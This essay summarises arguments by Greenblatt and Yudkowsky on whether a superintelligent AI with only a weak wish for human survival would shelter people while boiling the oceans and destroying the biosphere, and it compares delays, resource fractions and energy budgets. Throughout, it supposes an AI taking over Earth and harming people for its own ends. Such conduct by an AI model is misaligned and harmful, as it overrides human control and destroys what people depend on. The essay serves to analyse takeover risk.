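Greenblatt says that a weak wish to keep people alive wouldn't necessarily stop an AI from boiling the oceans and destroying the biosphere around people's shelters. He estimates that sheltering people would delay the AI by up to a month, and sparing Earth by up to a year or more. The AI would lose 15 trillionths of its resources to a month's delay and 180 trillionths to a year's, so one willing to give up 100 trillionths for people could accept only the shorter delay.

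A stronger wish for human survival might not help the biosphere either. An AI prepared to wait ten years to keep people alive could keep the same people alive in shelters with a month's delay, so it would have no reason to wait longer. It would spare Earth only if it wanted something that shelters couldn't provide. It might value wild plants and animals for themselves, or care what people want, and most people would want to live outdoors. Greenblatt expects an AI that kept people alive to do so partly out of respect for their wishes, which would favour sparing Earth. Uploading people would take even fewer resources than sheltering them, and an AI that counted uploads as survival would not need to preserve human bodies or forests.

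Building shelters for everyone would be a large project for an industry still on Earth. Yudkowsky calculates that 800 gigawatts, a twenty-fifth of the power people use now, would power every human body. But that is only the energy in the food, and growing it under lamps would take two to four times the world's present energy use. This would use 20 to 40 per cent of the power of an industry ten times today's size, but less than half a per cent for one a thousand times today's size. If machines cared only slightly about people, they might find it easier to leave the farmland alone while their industry was still small, and build the shelters once it had grown.

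No shelter of this kind could hold the biosphere. The world's plants store energy at about 130 trillion watts, and growing all of them under lamps would take several hundred times the energy people use today. The waste heat would ruin the climate outside. Machines could keep frozen seeds, some animals and the genetic sequences of many more species with few resources, but a working forest or ocean needs the area and sunlight that only the planet's surface provides.
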